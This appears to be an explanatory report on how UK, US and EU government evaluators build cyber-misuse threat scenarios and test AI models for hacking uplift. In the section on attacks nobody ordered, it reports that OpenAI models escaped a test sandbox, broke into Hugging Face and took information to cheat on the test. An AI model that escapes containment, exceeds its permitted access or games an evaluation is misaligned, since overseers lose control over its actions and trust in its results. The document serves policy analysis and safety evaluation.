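# Cyber-misuse threat scenarios in government testing of AI models

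## What is a cyber-misuse threat scenario, and why do evaluators start from one?

A cyber-misuse threat scenario describes how someone could use an AI model to attack computer systems. It specifies the attacker, the target, the steps of the attack, the model's role in them and the resulting harm. Governments test how useful advanced models would be to such attackers because a model that writes and repairs software well can also help people break into it.

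The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced models, often before release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and evaluates models for national-security risks under voluntary agreements with developers. The EU AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order told US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), so its earlier cyber assessments carry the old name.

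### A gang and a hospital

In one example scenario, a criminal group (the threat actor) wants money from a mid-sized hospital (the target). The group gathers information about the hospital's staff and systems, then breaks into one machine. It spreads through the network and acquires wider access rights until it can reach the patient records, which it copies out. It then runs ransomware, software that encrypts files so that the hospital can no longer use them, and demands payment for the key. If the hospital refuses, the group also threatens to publish the records, a tactic security agencies call double extortion. These ordered stages make up the attack chain.

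Attacks of this sort are common. The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in American health care in 2025, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026). Health care was the most targeted sector, well ahead of financial services, which had 447 incidents in all. The Medusa gang supplies ransomware to affiliates and pays "initial access brokers", who sell ready-made access to networks. It had hit more than 500 victims by August 2026, when federal agencies updated their warning about the group (AHA, 2026). In February 2026 an attack took the University of Mississippi Medical Center offline for nine days and closed all 35 of its outpatient clinics. Medusa later claimed responsibility and demanded $800,000, according to Paubox, which sells email security to health-care providers.

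Ransomware attacks on hospitals can harm patients as well as cost money. Between 2016 and 2021, nearly three quarters of ransomware attacks on American hospitals affected patient care, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*. Hospitals diverted ambulances, lost their electronic systems and postponed scheduled treatment. Patients at nearby hospitals can suffer too. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, cites work by Pham and colleagues on hospitals near one that was attacked. Among patients who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital, survival with a good neurological outcome fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. The size of that drop is uncertain because a single attack yields few such cases. A scenario that counted only the ransom would omit the harm to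 patients, and an evaluator using it would rank the attack too low.

American guidance covers much the same parts. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), recommends that developers list "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile identifies the threat actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the relevance of the model's capabilities to each task, and the harm itself. Because the profile covers each task, a developer considering the hospital case would have to go through the chain stage by stage and ask where a model would make any difference.

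### What a model adds

Suppose the gang gets in through the server that lets doctors work from home. The server's software contains a vulnerability, or flaw, and the gang needs an exploit, which is code or a method that uses the flaw to gain access. If the software's maker knows about the flaw and has issued a fix, the gang depends on the hospital being slow to install it. If the maker does not know, the flaw is called a zero-day. No fix exists yet, so a hospital that installs updates promptly is as exposed as one that doesn't. The U.S. AI Safety Institute takes the high price of zero-days on the grey market as a sign that many attackers still cannot afford to develop them.

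A model could help at almost any stage. It could compile background on the staff, draft the message that fools a clerk, look for a vulnerability, write the exploit, or carry out the spread through the network with little supervision. Uplift is the increase in what the gang can do with the model, compared with the same gang without it. The institute sorts such gains into three kinds:

- automation, where the gang attacks more hospitals with the same people;
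- attainment, where more of its attempts succeed, for instance because it can now use techniques that used to be beyond it;
- accessibility, where people who could not have attacked a hospital at all become able to.

How much uplift a model's skill provides depends on what was limiting the attacker. A bottleneck is a stage that limits attackers because it is slow, expensive or needs rare skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one intrusion takes a skilled gang member ten working days, six of them spent moving through the hospital's network. A model that halves those six days cuts the intrusion to seven days, and if skilled time is the only limit, the gang can attack about 43% more hospitals in a year. A model that halves a one-day task, such as researching the staff, cuts the intrusion to nine and a half days, a gain of about 5%. A model that writes excellent ransomware might provide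 almost no uplift, because an affiliate of a group like Medusa gets the ransomware from someone else.

Cheaper labour can also change who is worth attacking. The institute points to targets that now yield too little to interest expert operators but that automation could make profitable. A small clinic, for example, may be safer partly because skilled intruders can earn more by attacking other targets.

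Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what existing tools and models already allow. It uses a different baseline from uplift. If five other models can already write the same exploit, a sixth may give the gang a large uplift over working with no model but add almost no marginal risk, because the gang could have used one of the five. The guidelines sensibly adopt marginal risk as their measure because it keeps evaluators from blaming a new model for harm that would have happened anyway. But when evaluators compare each release only with the one before, each increase can look small while the total risk climbs. Also reporting how each release compares with what attackers could do before any model could help them would guard against this.

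### One score, three attackers

In July 2026 AISI and CAISI published a joint study of Kimi K3, an openly downloadable Chinese model. One of the tests in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), ExploitBench, measures whether a model can develop a complete working exploit for a vulnerability it is given. If a model succeeded in half of its attempts, whether that was worrying would depend on who was using it.

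This score gives little evidence that the model helps a novice. The test supplies the vulnerability, but a novice would have to find one, find a hospital that has it, and then get through all the later stages, which the test does not cover. If the model could get the novice through those stages too, the novice might gain more than anyone else, but it would take a different test to find out.

The gang can already carry out the rest of the attack: spreading through the network, setting a ransom and collecting it. A model that supplies working exploits soon after a flaw becomes public, before the hospital has installed the fix, might remove the stage that slows the gang down. A 50% success rate would be more than enough, since the gang can have the model try again until something works.

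A state intelligence agency employs people who write exploits, so the model may only save it time. If its target is a closely watched government network, one failed attempt can expose the whole operation, so a 50% success rate is poor. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also distinguishes tasks that tolerate repeated attempts from tasks that demand accuracy each time. It also says that automated vulnerability discovery belongs in separate threat profiles for a criminal organisation and for a nation state.

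Carter Musheno uses a ladder to explain why a model's effect depends on who is using it in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A harmful outcome lies behind a gate at a certain height, and each actor has part of a ladder made of expertise, money, infrastructure and access. A model adds rungs, but the same rungs that bring one actor to the gate can leave another far below it. Musheno therefore wants tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model.

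The scenario determines how evaluators design a test and interpret its score. They must decide whether a person works alongside the model or the model works alone. They must also decide how hard the target should be, since a common flaw in a website is far easier to exploit than one in a hardened operating system. Other decisions include the computing budget, which should resemble what the attacker would pay, which defences to switch on, and what success rate counts as dangerous. Most of these questions have at least a rough answer for the gang and the hospital, but none has an answer for "hacking ability" in general.

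Scores have some value even without a scenario. If a new model does worse than freely available ones on standard hacking exercises, it is probably no more dangerous than they are at finding real vulnerabilities, and evaluators can learn this with little effort. But the scores only rank the models. When a model comes out on top, evaluators can't tell from the ranking how much its lead would help an attacker.

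Evaluators who work from scenarios can miss misuse that the scenarios don't describe. The institute acknowledges that general-purpose models make misuse hard to foresee, and it advises developers to base their threat profiles on real data, case studies and expert opinion and to keep adding to the list. This helps, but past cases come mostly from attackers who had weaker models or none, so an attack that becomes practical only with a strong model may have no precedent to study.

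### Scenario, capability, test and requirement

Public discussion of AI and hacking often runs four things together. The hospital example keeps them apart.

| Term | Meaning | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | An account of a whole attack, from attacker to harm | A gang uses a model to break into a hospital, steal its records and encrypt its files |
| Capability | Something a model is able to do | Turning a known vulnerability into a working exploit |
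| Test | A procedure that measures a capability | ExploitBench |
| Requirement | Something a law or a testing programme asks of a developer | Letting an evaluator examine the model before release |

Confusing a test with a capability can falsely reassure evaluators, because a model may fail an exercise only because it was given clumsy instructions or denied a tool that any human expert would use. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore tells evaluators to try to get the model's best performance, which the field calls elicitation. Evaluators can also raise a false alarm if they treat a capability as though it were a scenario. Harm usually takes a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. For example, a model that can write exploits may not be able to do the other tasks involved in extorting a hospital.

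A "requirement" can be a legal duty, such as those the EU's AI Act places on developers, or a condition of joining a voluntary programme. The White House finished a framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, stressed that the government was inviting laboratories to take part, not compelling them, so a company can decline without breaking the law. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported for Reuters that an official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results.

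### Attacks that nobody ordered

All of these examples are misuse because a person decides to attack and directs the model. Evaluators now also encounter models that attack without being asked. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet during an internal test of their hacking skills. According to CSIS's summary of OpenAI's preliminary account, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, widened their access rights, moved across systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. There they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

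Much of that chain would fit the hospital attack, except for who chose to attack. People at OpenAI had given the models a task, but nobody had told the models to break into another company.

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies tried to draw this line formally. NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance on incidents during training and evaluation. Its central term is "uninstructed". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the term describes an action that neither the operator nor any hostile outsider directed the model to take. So if an outsider hides commands in a web page and a model reads and obeys them, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed. An outsider who steers a hospital's own AI assistant into leaking records is therefore committing misuse, even though the hospital's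 staff didn't ask for the leak.

A test of whether a model can write exploits is relevant both to attacks directed by a person and to attacks a model carries out uninstructed, because both use the same skill. Other parts of the analysis do not apply to uninstructed attacks. Marginal risk is measured against the tools an attacker already has, and an uninstructed attack has no such attacker. There is also no malicious request for safeguards to refuse and no criminal's account to close. An uninstructed attack could also start from the evaluators' own test environment, and the October guidance tells organisations to design their controls expecting AI agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in them.

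## Who requires cyber tests of AI models, and on what authority?

As of December 2026, EU law requires developers of the most advanced models to examine them for cyber misuse. Britain and the American federal government have no such law. In California, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has since January 2026 required large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The Act does not require them to give government testers their models, so British and American evaluators need developers' consent. These evaluators already run tests, while the EU is still paying contractors to design its own.

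| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | The AI Act, a binding regulation | Agreements with developers | Agreements with developers, plus a voluntary framework under a 2026 executive order |
| Government testers | The AI Office and its contractors | AISI | CAISSI and the National Security Agency |
| If a developer refuses | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; restriction or withdrawal of the model | No penalty | No penalty under the order |
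| Pass mark for cyber | Thresholds to come from workshops with contractors | None in law | Classified |

### A duty in European law

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Such a risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on a model. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts cyber misuse among these risks. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to misuse or break the model), and to assess and reduce the risks they find.

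Providers have had this duty since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can request information about a model, request access to test it, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be up to €600 million for a company with €20 billion in sales. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A recall would do little about an openly downloadable model such as Kimi K3, because a gang that had already downloaded it could keep using its copy.

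The EU AI Act does not set a score at which a model becomes too dangerous. A voluntary Code of Practice fills in some of the detail. Providers must meet their duties under the Act, either by following the Code or in some other way. According to the Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter requires providers to test models themselves and also bring in qualified independent evaluators. Providers then send any outside reports to the AI Office, along with their own report on the model.

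About 1,000 participants helped draft the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, written in 2025 during the drafting, reports that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, claimed large technology companies had used privileged access to weaken the text. The Commission replied that everyone had the same opportunity to take part.

Finding people to do the tests is now a bigger difficulty. The Commission concedes that most of the leading pre-release testers are based outside the EU. It plans to set up an EU evaluation body in 2027, whose work must include cybersecurity, and to propose criteria for qualified evaluators. The body will supply evidence about models and their safeguards but won't certify that a model complies with the Act.

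The same plan includes a separate, secure testing platform, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre aim to build by late 2026. Public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure will use it to learn how well models can defend systems, for example by finding flaws or helping after a break-in. The results may help a hospital choose a security tool, but they will not show whether a developer has met its legal duty.

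### The contracts behind the European tests

The AI Office needs its own tests to enforce the AI Act, and it is buying much of the expertise. The European Commission's call for bids, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032), sets out the work and cites three articles of the Act as the reason for the purchase. Articles 89 and 92 let the AI Office monitor compliance and evaluate models, and Article 93 lets the Commission request mitigations or restrict a model's availability.

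The tender is worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute, and has six lots. Five lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control over AI systems; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth pays for software and computing infrastructure to test models that act as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools.

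For each of the five risks, the contractor first organises workshops with the AI Office, which must produce a risk model, a set of risk scenarios and corresponding thresholds. The contractor then builds new evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission, fits existing public tests into the same framework, and writes a standard procedure and reporting template. The AI Office can also order more complex work, such as an uplift study.

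In the gang and hospital example, a workshop would have to settle which stage of the attack holds the gang back and how much help from a model at that stage would be too much. Only then would the contractor know what to measure. Agreeing on the threshold before the test exists is sensible because that makes it harder to adjust the threshold to fit the newest models' scores. But the workshop might pick a threshold that nobody can measure well, and the contractor would then have to replace it with one that is easier to measure.

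Keeping the tools private stops developers from training a model on the test questions, but it also means that outside researchers can't check whether the questions are any good. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing the scenarios and thresholds while withholding the test items, but it does not commit to doing so in the notice.

The notice does not name a winner for the cyber lot, but contractors on other lots have identified themselves. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) announced that the nonprofit would lead the weapons lot with SecureBio and SaferAI, and would do adversarial testing as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. In the same week, the consultancy Technopolis Group posted *AI safety project work* (2026), a notice about the sociotechnical lot. For the cyber lot, no risk model, scenario, threshold or comparable announcement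 appears to be public.

It may be early to expect one. FAR.AI describes a three-year programme. If the cyber contractor started at about the same time and works for the same length of time, it will finish in early 2029, two and a half years after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The workshops come first, so usable thresholds could arrive well before then. The €9.08 million budget is modest, though. Split evenly over six lots and three years, it comes to about €500,000 per lot per year, enough for a handful of specialists, but the actual split will differ because the scope of the work varies by lot.

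Until the contractors deliver their work, the AI Office can demand access to a model but has to rely on public tests, outside reports and its own staff to judge what it finds. A developer that disputes a finding on cyber risk could reasonably ask which threshold its model had crossed.

### British testing by agreement

Developers give AISI access to their models by agreement, because AISI is not a regulator and no statute lets it demand a model. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but no law has since given AISI a right of access.

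Money is less of a constraint for Britain's AISI than it is in Brussels. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives the American centre's allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which would put AISI at roughly $80 million. AISI also hires outside help with cyber tests. Find Tender's contract notice *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* records an award on 1 July 2025 after 18 bids. That is a healthy number for such specialised work, and it suggests that Britain has the kind of evaluator market the Commission hopes to create.

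AISI can learn about real attackers from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the UK on cyber defence. When ministers gave AISI its present name in February 2025, they said it would build on the NCSC's expertise. The connection can make scenarios more realistic, since the NCSC sees incidents that victims never publicise, but it gives AISI no extra power over developers.

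An institute that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one. AISI may resist that pressure entirely, but readers of its reports cannot confirm that it does. Openly downloadable models avoid this problem because evaluators can test them without permission, as AISI and its American counterpart did with Kimi K3. But by then attackers can download the model too, and it is too late for evaluators to warn anyone before release.

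### American guidance that stayed a draft

The United States has changed course more often. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. The legal basis for this requirement was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. The order also called for guidance on managing the risks of such models.

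One product of that order was AI 800-1, NIST's draft on misuse risk, which is the source of the threat profiles in the hospital example. NIST's official notice, *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* ("AISI" here is the American institute), traces the draft to section 4.1(a)(ii) of Biden's order. NIST released the first draft in July 2024 and closed the first round of comments that September.

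NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* says that more than 70 experts commented on the first draft. The second draft added appendices on cyber misuse and on methods of evaluating models, and put more weight on marginal risk. Five days later President Trump revoked Biden's order, but NIST kept the second round of comments open until 15 March 2025.

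NIST seems never to have finished its guidelines on managing misuse risk. In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed them as "in consultation". In March 2026, NIST's own list, *Guidelines* (2024), still showed only the second draft. Meanwhile the centre had moved on to AI 800-2, another document in the series. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) describes it as a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models.

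A developer that ignores AI 800-1 therefore breaks no rule. Even a final version would have been voluntary, and the order behind it is no longer in force. Its method is still useful to evaluators who want to derive a test from a threat actor.

### What the laboratories agreed to

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute that wrote the draft, dropping "safety" from its title and calling it CAISI, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. He told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with cybersecurity among its priorities.

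Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated the terms to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

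Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed. This matters particularly for cyber tests because a public model may refuse to write an exploit, and testing it would then measure how well it refuses. An attacker who gets past the refusals can use the model's underlying skill, so evaluators need to measure that skill directly. They can then test the safeguards separately.

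The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Evaluators there could use material the government would never put in a public benchmark, such as vulnerabilities it has not disclosed. Experts from across government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The public learns little about these agreements and tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every leading developer. The Commerce Department took down its page about the 2026 agreements within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

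### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up tests of AI models.

The process starts with a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order does not mention CAISI, but it gives a consulting role to NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

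A developer may then ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition. If it does, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The aim is to give defenders a head start. Another part of the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help with security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A hospital's software supplier with early access to a model that finds flaws well could fix some of them before a gang gets the same model.

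The upper limit is 30 days, though earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* interprets the cut as a compromise between officials concerned with national security and officials opposed to regulation. In the shorter window, evaluators who need to adapt their tools to a new model, run long simulated attacks and repeat them will have to skip some of this work or do it after the trusted partners have the model.

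Section 3 also may not be read as requiring a licence or approval for new models. So if the NSA found that a model could guide a novice through every step of the attack on the hospital, nothing in that section would let it stop the release. The order's main threat of punishment is for people who misuse a model. It directs the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers.

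According to the Congressional Research Service, dangerous models could go undetected if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the problem. A developer worried about delay has some reason not to take part, since it learns whether its model is covered only by coming forward. But a developer that cooperates gets a skilled outside check and closer ties with defence agencies, which are also potential customers.

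The government has gone beyond persuasion. The Congressional Research Service mentions, without explaining the legal basis, that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies also want to keep selling to the government. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that technology companies were proposing ideas for keeping federal contracts going while they worked with the White House on unpublished safety measures. A company may therefore have good reason to submit a model even if it has no legal duty to do so.

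### What the framework leaves unpublished

Stanciuc reported that the testing framework met its August deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun by 4 August. As of mid-October, the government had still not published the framework, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that have agreed to it, but the full list is uncertain. The NSA's deputy director would not name the participants, although the agency has a key role in the programme, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

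The public does not know which tasks make up the benchmark, what computing budget a model gets, how often it must succeed, or what score makes it a covered model. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some laboratories may know more.

There are good reasons to keep part of this secret, because a published task list would let developers train for the test and could show foreign intelligence services which attacks the NSA thinks models are capable of. These reasons apply much less to outlines of the scenarios or to the number of models tested. Without at least that information, nobody outside the programme can tell whether a model that helps a criminal gang would meet the threshold, or only one that helps a state intelligence agency.

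In a statement of 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other federal cyber offices said that American developers had told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The offices assessed the findings with the companies and concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. They did not say which systems are affected. The conclusion may well be right, and naming a weak system could help attackers, but a bank or a hospital cannot check the conclusion for itself.

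### Who controls American testing now

By the autumn it was unclear who led the American centre, now called CAISSI. It had lost one director within days of hiring him in April and his successor a few months later, so the head of NIST was also running the centre. It had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why, the Associated Press reported in November.

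The administration was meanwhile planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information that CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed on 12 October. An official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and because so little is published, outsiders would struggle to notice a softened result.

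The administration has also encouraged companies to police themselves. On 29 September the heads of several leading developers joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls on companies to monitor their models during training and use, commission independent outside assessments and set up board committees to act on the results, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The accord calls for safeguards in areas including cyber security. It is voluntary, though the White House calls it "morally binding". By November the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

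An auditor invited by a company depends on that company for access. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests models, told Congress in September that, at OpenAI's invitation, METR had investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. Johnson reports that nondisclosure agreements limit what METR's researchers can say about parts of that work. A government tester with a legal right of access would not need an invitation, though it might face its own secrecy rules.

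In a letter of 13 October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, called for a larger federal role. They want CAISSI to lead the development of measurable standards that address cyberattacks and automated attacks on critical infrastructure. They also want CAISSI, the national laboratories and the Department of Energy to become test sites, with universities and other qualified evaluators taking part. Some proposals already before Congress go further than the executive order. According to the Congressional Research Service, one of them, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

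The senators addressed their letter to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. Clayton also leads the Super Intelligence Force, a group President Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. The group has 120 days to make recommendations on matters including cybersecurity and how AI companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. That period ends at the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

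## Which attack scenarios do the official documents name?

The American benchmark is secret, but four public texts indicate which attacks governments have in mind. They are the cyber appendix to NIST's draft guidelines on misuse, the entry on cyber offence in the EU's Code of Practice, a definition in President Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110, and the cyber-misuse part of AISI's research agenda. All four mention finding flaws in software. Three mention attacks on critical infrastructure, and only the NIST appendix mentions worms, which are programs that spread between machines by themselves.

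The NIST appendix is twelve pages long, while the European entry is two sentences. The appendix is newer than the rest of NIST's guidelines. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft of the guidelines, from July 2024, did little more than list the automation of offensive cyber operations among the known dangers.

### How the American draft groups attackers

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers group attackers who do similar things, because a developer cannot predict how every attacker would use its model but also cannot treat them all alike. It recommends starting with the groups that security staff already use to plan their defences.

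The main division among attackers is by motive, between hackers associated with a state and criminals who want money. Some criminals encrypt or leak data for ransom, while others steal intellectual property, such as designs and formulas. Some state hackers spy and others sabotage. Attackers also differ in sophistication, meaning the expertise and resources to develop their own effective techniques. A sophisticated group may have zero-days and its own software, while a less sophisticated one gets in by simpler routes with tools anyone can obtain.

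The institute also lists sellers of zero-days or network access, "hacktivists" who attack for a cause, and individuals who want to do harm. Even a small number of sellers may matter a lot, because gangs such as Medusa buy network access from brokers, and a model that helps one broker find more openings helps every gang that buys from that broker.

Grouping attackers by sophistication is less reliable for AI misuse, because a capable model may supply the expertise that separates a sophisticated group from an ordinary one. A gang that has only used off-the-shelf tools could start using zero-days. The institute partly allows for this by advising developers to update their groupings of attackers as details of real misuse emerge, but some attacks will have happened by then.

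### Automation, attainment and accessibility

The worst scenarios need not involve a new kind of attack. The institute expects that many of them may consist of familiar attacks that become much more common or more effective. Its three kinds of gain from a model each affect one factor in a simple product:

*successful attacks = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × share of attempts that succeed*

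Accessibility increases the number of attackers, automation increases the attempts each one can make, and attainment increases the share that succeed. As an invented example, suppose 50 groups each attempt 20 attacks a year and one in ten succeeds, giving 100 successful attacks. Doubling any one factor gives 200, and doubling all three gives 800. In practice the factors affect one another. Newcomers who depend on a model would probably succeed less often than experienced gangs, so twice as many attackers would not mean twice as many successes.

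The institute's examples of automation are compiling public information about a target and customising malicious software for each victim. Attackers may need to do both, and both take time.

One of its examples of attainment is spearphishing, which means sending a deceptive message written for a particular person. Such messages may fool people more often than generic ones, but they take longer to write. With a model that writes them quickly, a gang that used to send generic messages could switch to tailored ones and fool more people, which is attainment. The model could also help a gang that already tailored its messages by hand to send more of them, which is automation.

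The example of accessibility is a model that coaches a non-expert through each phase of an attack. The institute specifies that the model would have to be reliable as well as proficient. This is demanding because a novice may not notice bad advice that an expert would often catch, and one mistake in the middle of the attack chain can end the attempt.

### What past attacks suggest

Counting attacks works well for crimes that happen every day but can miss a disaster that happens once in a decade. To find such scenarios, the institute suggests studying significant past attacks or running war games with experts.

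The institute's main example is worms, which caused several of the most expensive cyberattacks in history. Its notes cite NotPetya and WannaCry, both from 2017. The American and British governments blamed WannaCry on North Korea. Once released, a worm can keep spreading without an operator and reach organisations that the attacker never chose. The institute concludes only that worms may be a high-impact scenario, and a few cases can't support a much stronger conclusion.

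These cases show how much damage a worm can do, but they are weaker evidence that a model would make another one more likely. Both worms spread using an exploit leaked from the NSA, so their creators did not have to find the flaw themselves. A model that could find a comparable flaw and write the exploit might replace such a leak. If so, testing whether models can find and exploit serious flaws would also provide some evidence about whether they make worms more likely.

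Lists of costly attacks also overrepresent attacks that are easy to notice. The whole industry knew when NotPetya crippled the shipping company Maersk, but a spy who copies a weapons design undetected adds nothing to the recorded losses. Evaluators who chose scenarios only from known losses would therefore tend to neglect espionage.

### The wording in Brussels, Washington and London

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) names the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". This covers models that significantly lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increase an attack's potential impact. The examples are automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling. Lower barriers to entry are much the same as what NIST calls accessibility, and attack scaling is close to what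 it calls automation.

The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum list. Attacks on critical systems follow that word, so a provider that follows the Code has to consider them. The four techniques come after "e.g.", so they are probably illustrations. A provider could then study other routes to the same harm, but could also argue that one of the four doesn't matter for its model.

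Executive Order 14110 identified the cyber threat by attack technique. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that performs very well, or that someone could easily modify to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its cyber example was a model that made possible "powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many kinds of target. A model that was very good at deceiving employees but poor at finding flaws would not have matched this example, but it might still have met the definition, because the order introduced its examples with "such as".

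The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives two examples of malicious activity, "attacks on critical national infrastructure systems and the scaling of profitable cybercrime". AISI works with the NCSC and other government experts to identify scenarios that could cause significant harm, then defines the capabilities a model would need to bring them about. It chooses which risks to study by considering whether they could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes them worse, and whether a government body is best placed to deliver the solutions.

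These differences would matter for a model that let amateurs run thousands of simple scams against small firms. AISI's agenda clearly covers such a model. The European entry might not, since the attacks would be large in scale but not sophisticated, although the part about lowering barriers to entry suggests it could. The cyber example in Executive Order 14110 would not cover the model unless the scams relied on finding and exploiting software flaws.

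### Seven scenarios

Together, the texts point to seven main scenarios, but none describes any scenario in full, from attacker to harm. Readers can usually infer the missing parts from NIST's actor groups or from how such attacks work.

| Scenario | U.S. AI Safety Institute | *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | Executive Order 14110 (cyber example) | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
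| Mass cybercrime | Named | Implied by "attack scaling" | Not named | Named |
| Intrusion into a company network | Mainly as something to test | Implied by "operational use" | Not named | As something to test |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Named | Named | Not named | Named |
| Espionage and theft of intellectual property | Named | Not in the cyber entry | Not named | Only theft of AI models |
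| Self-spreading malware | Named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
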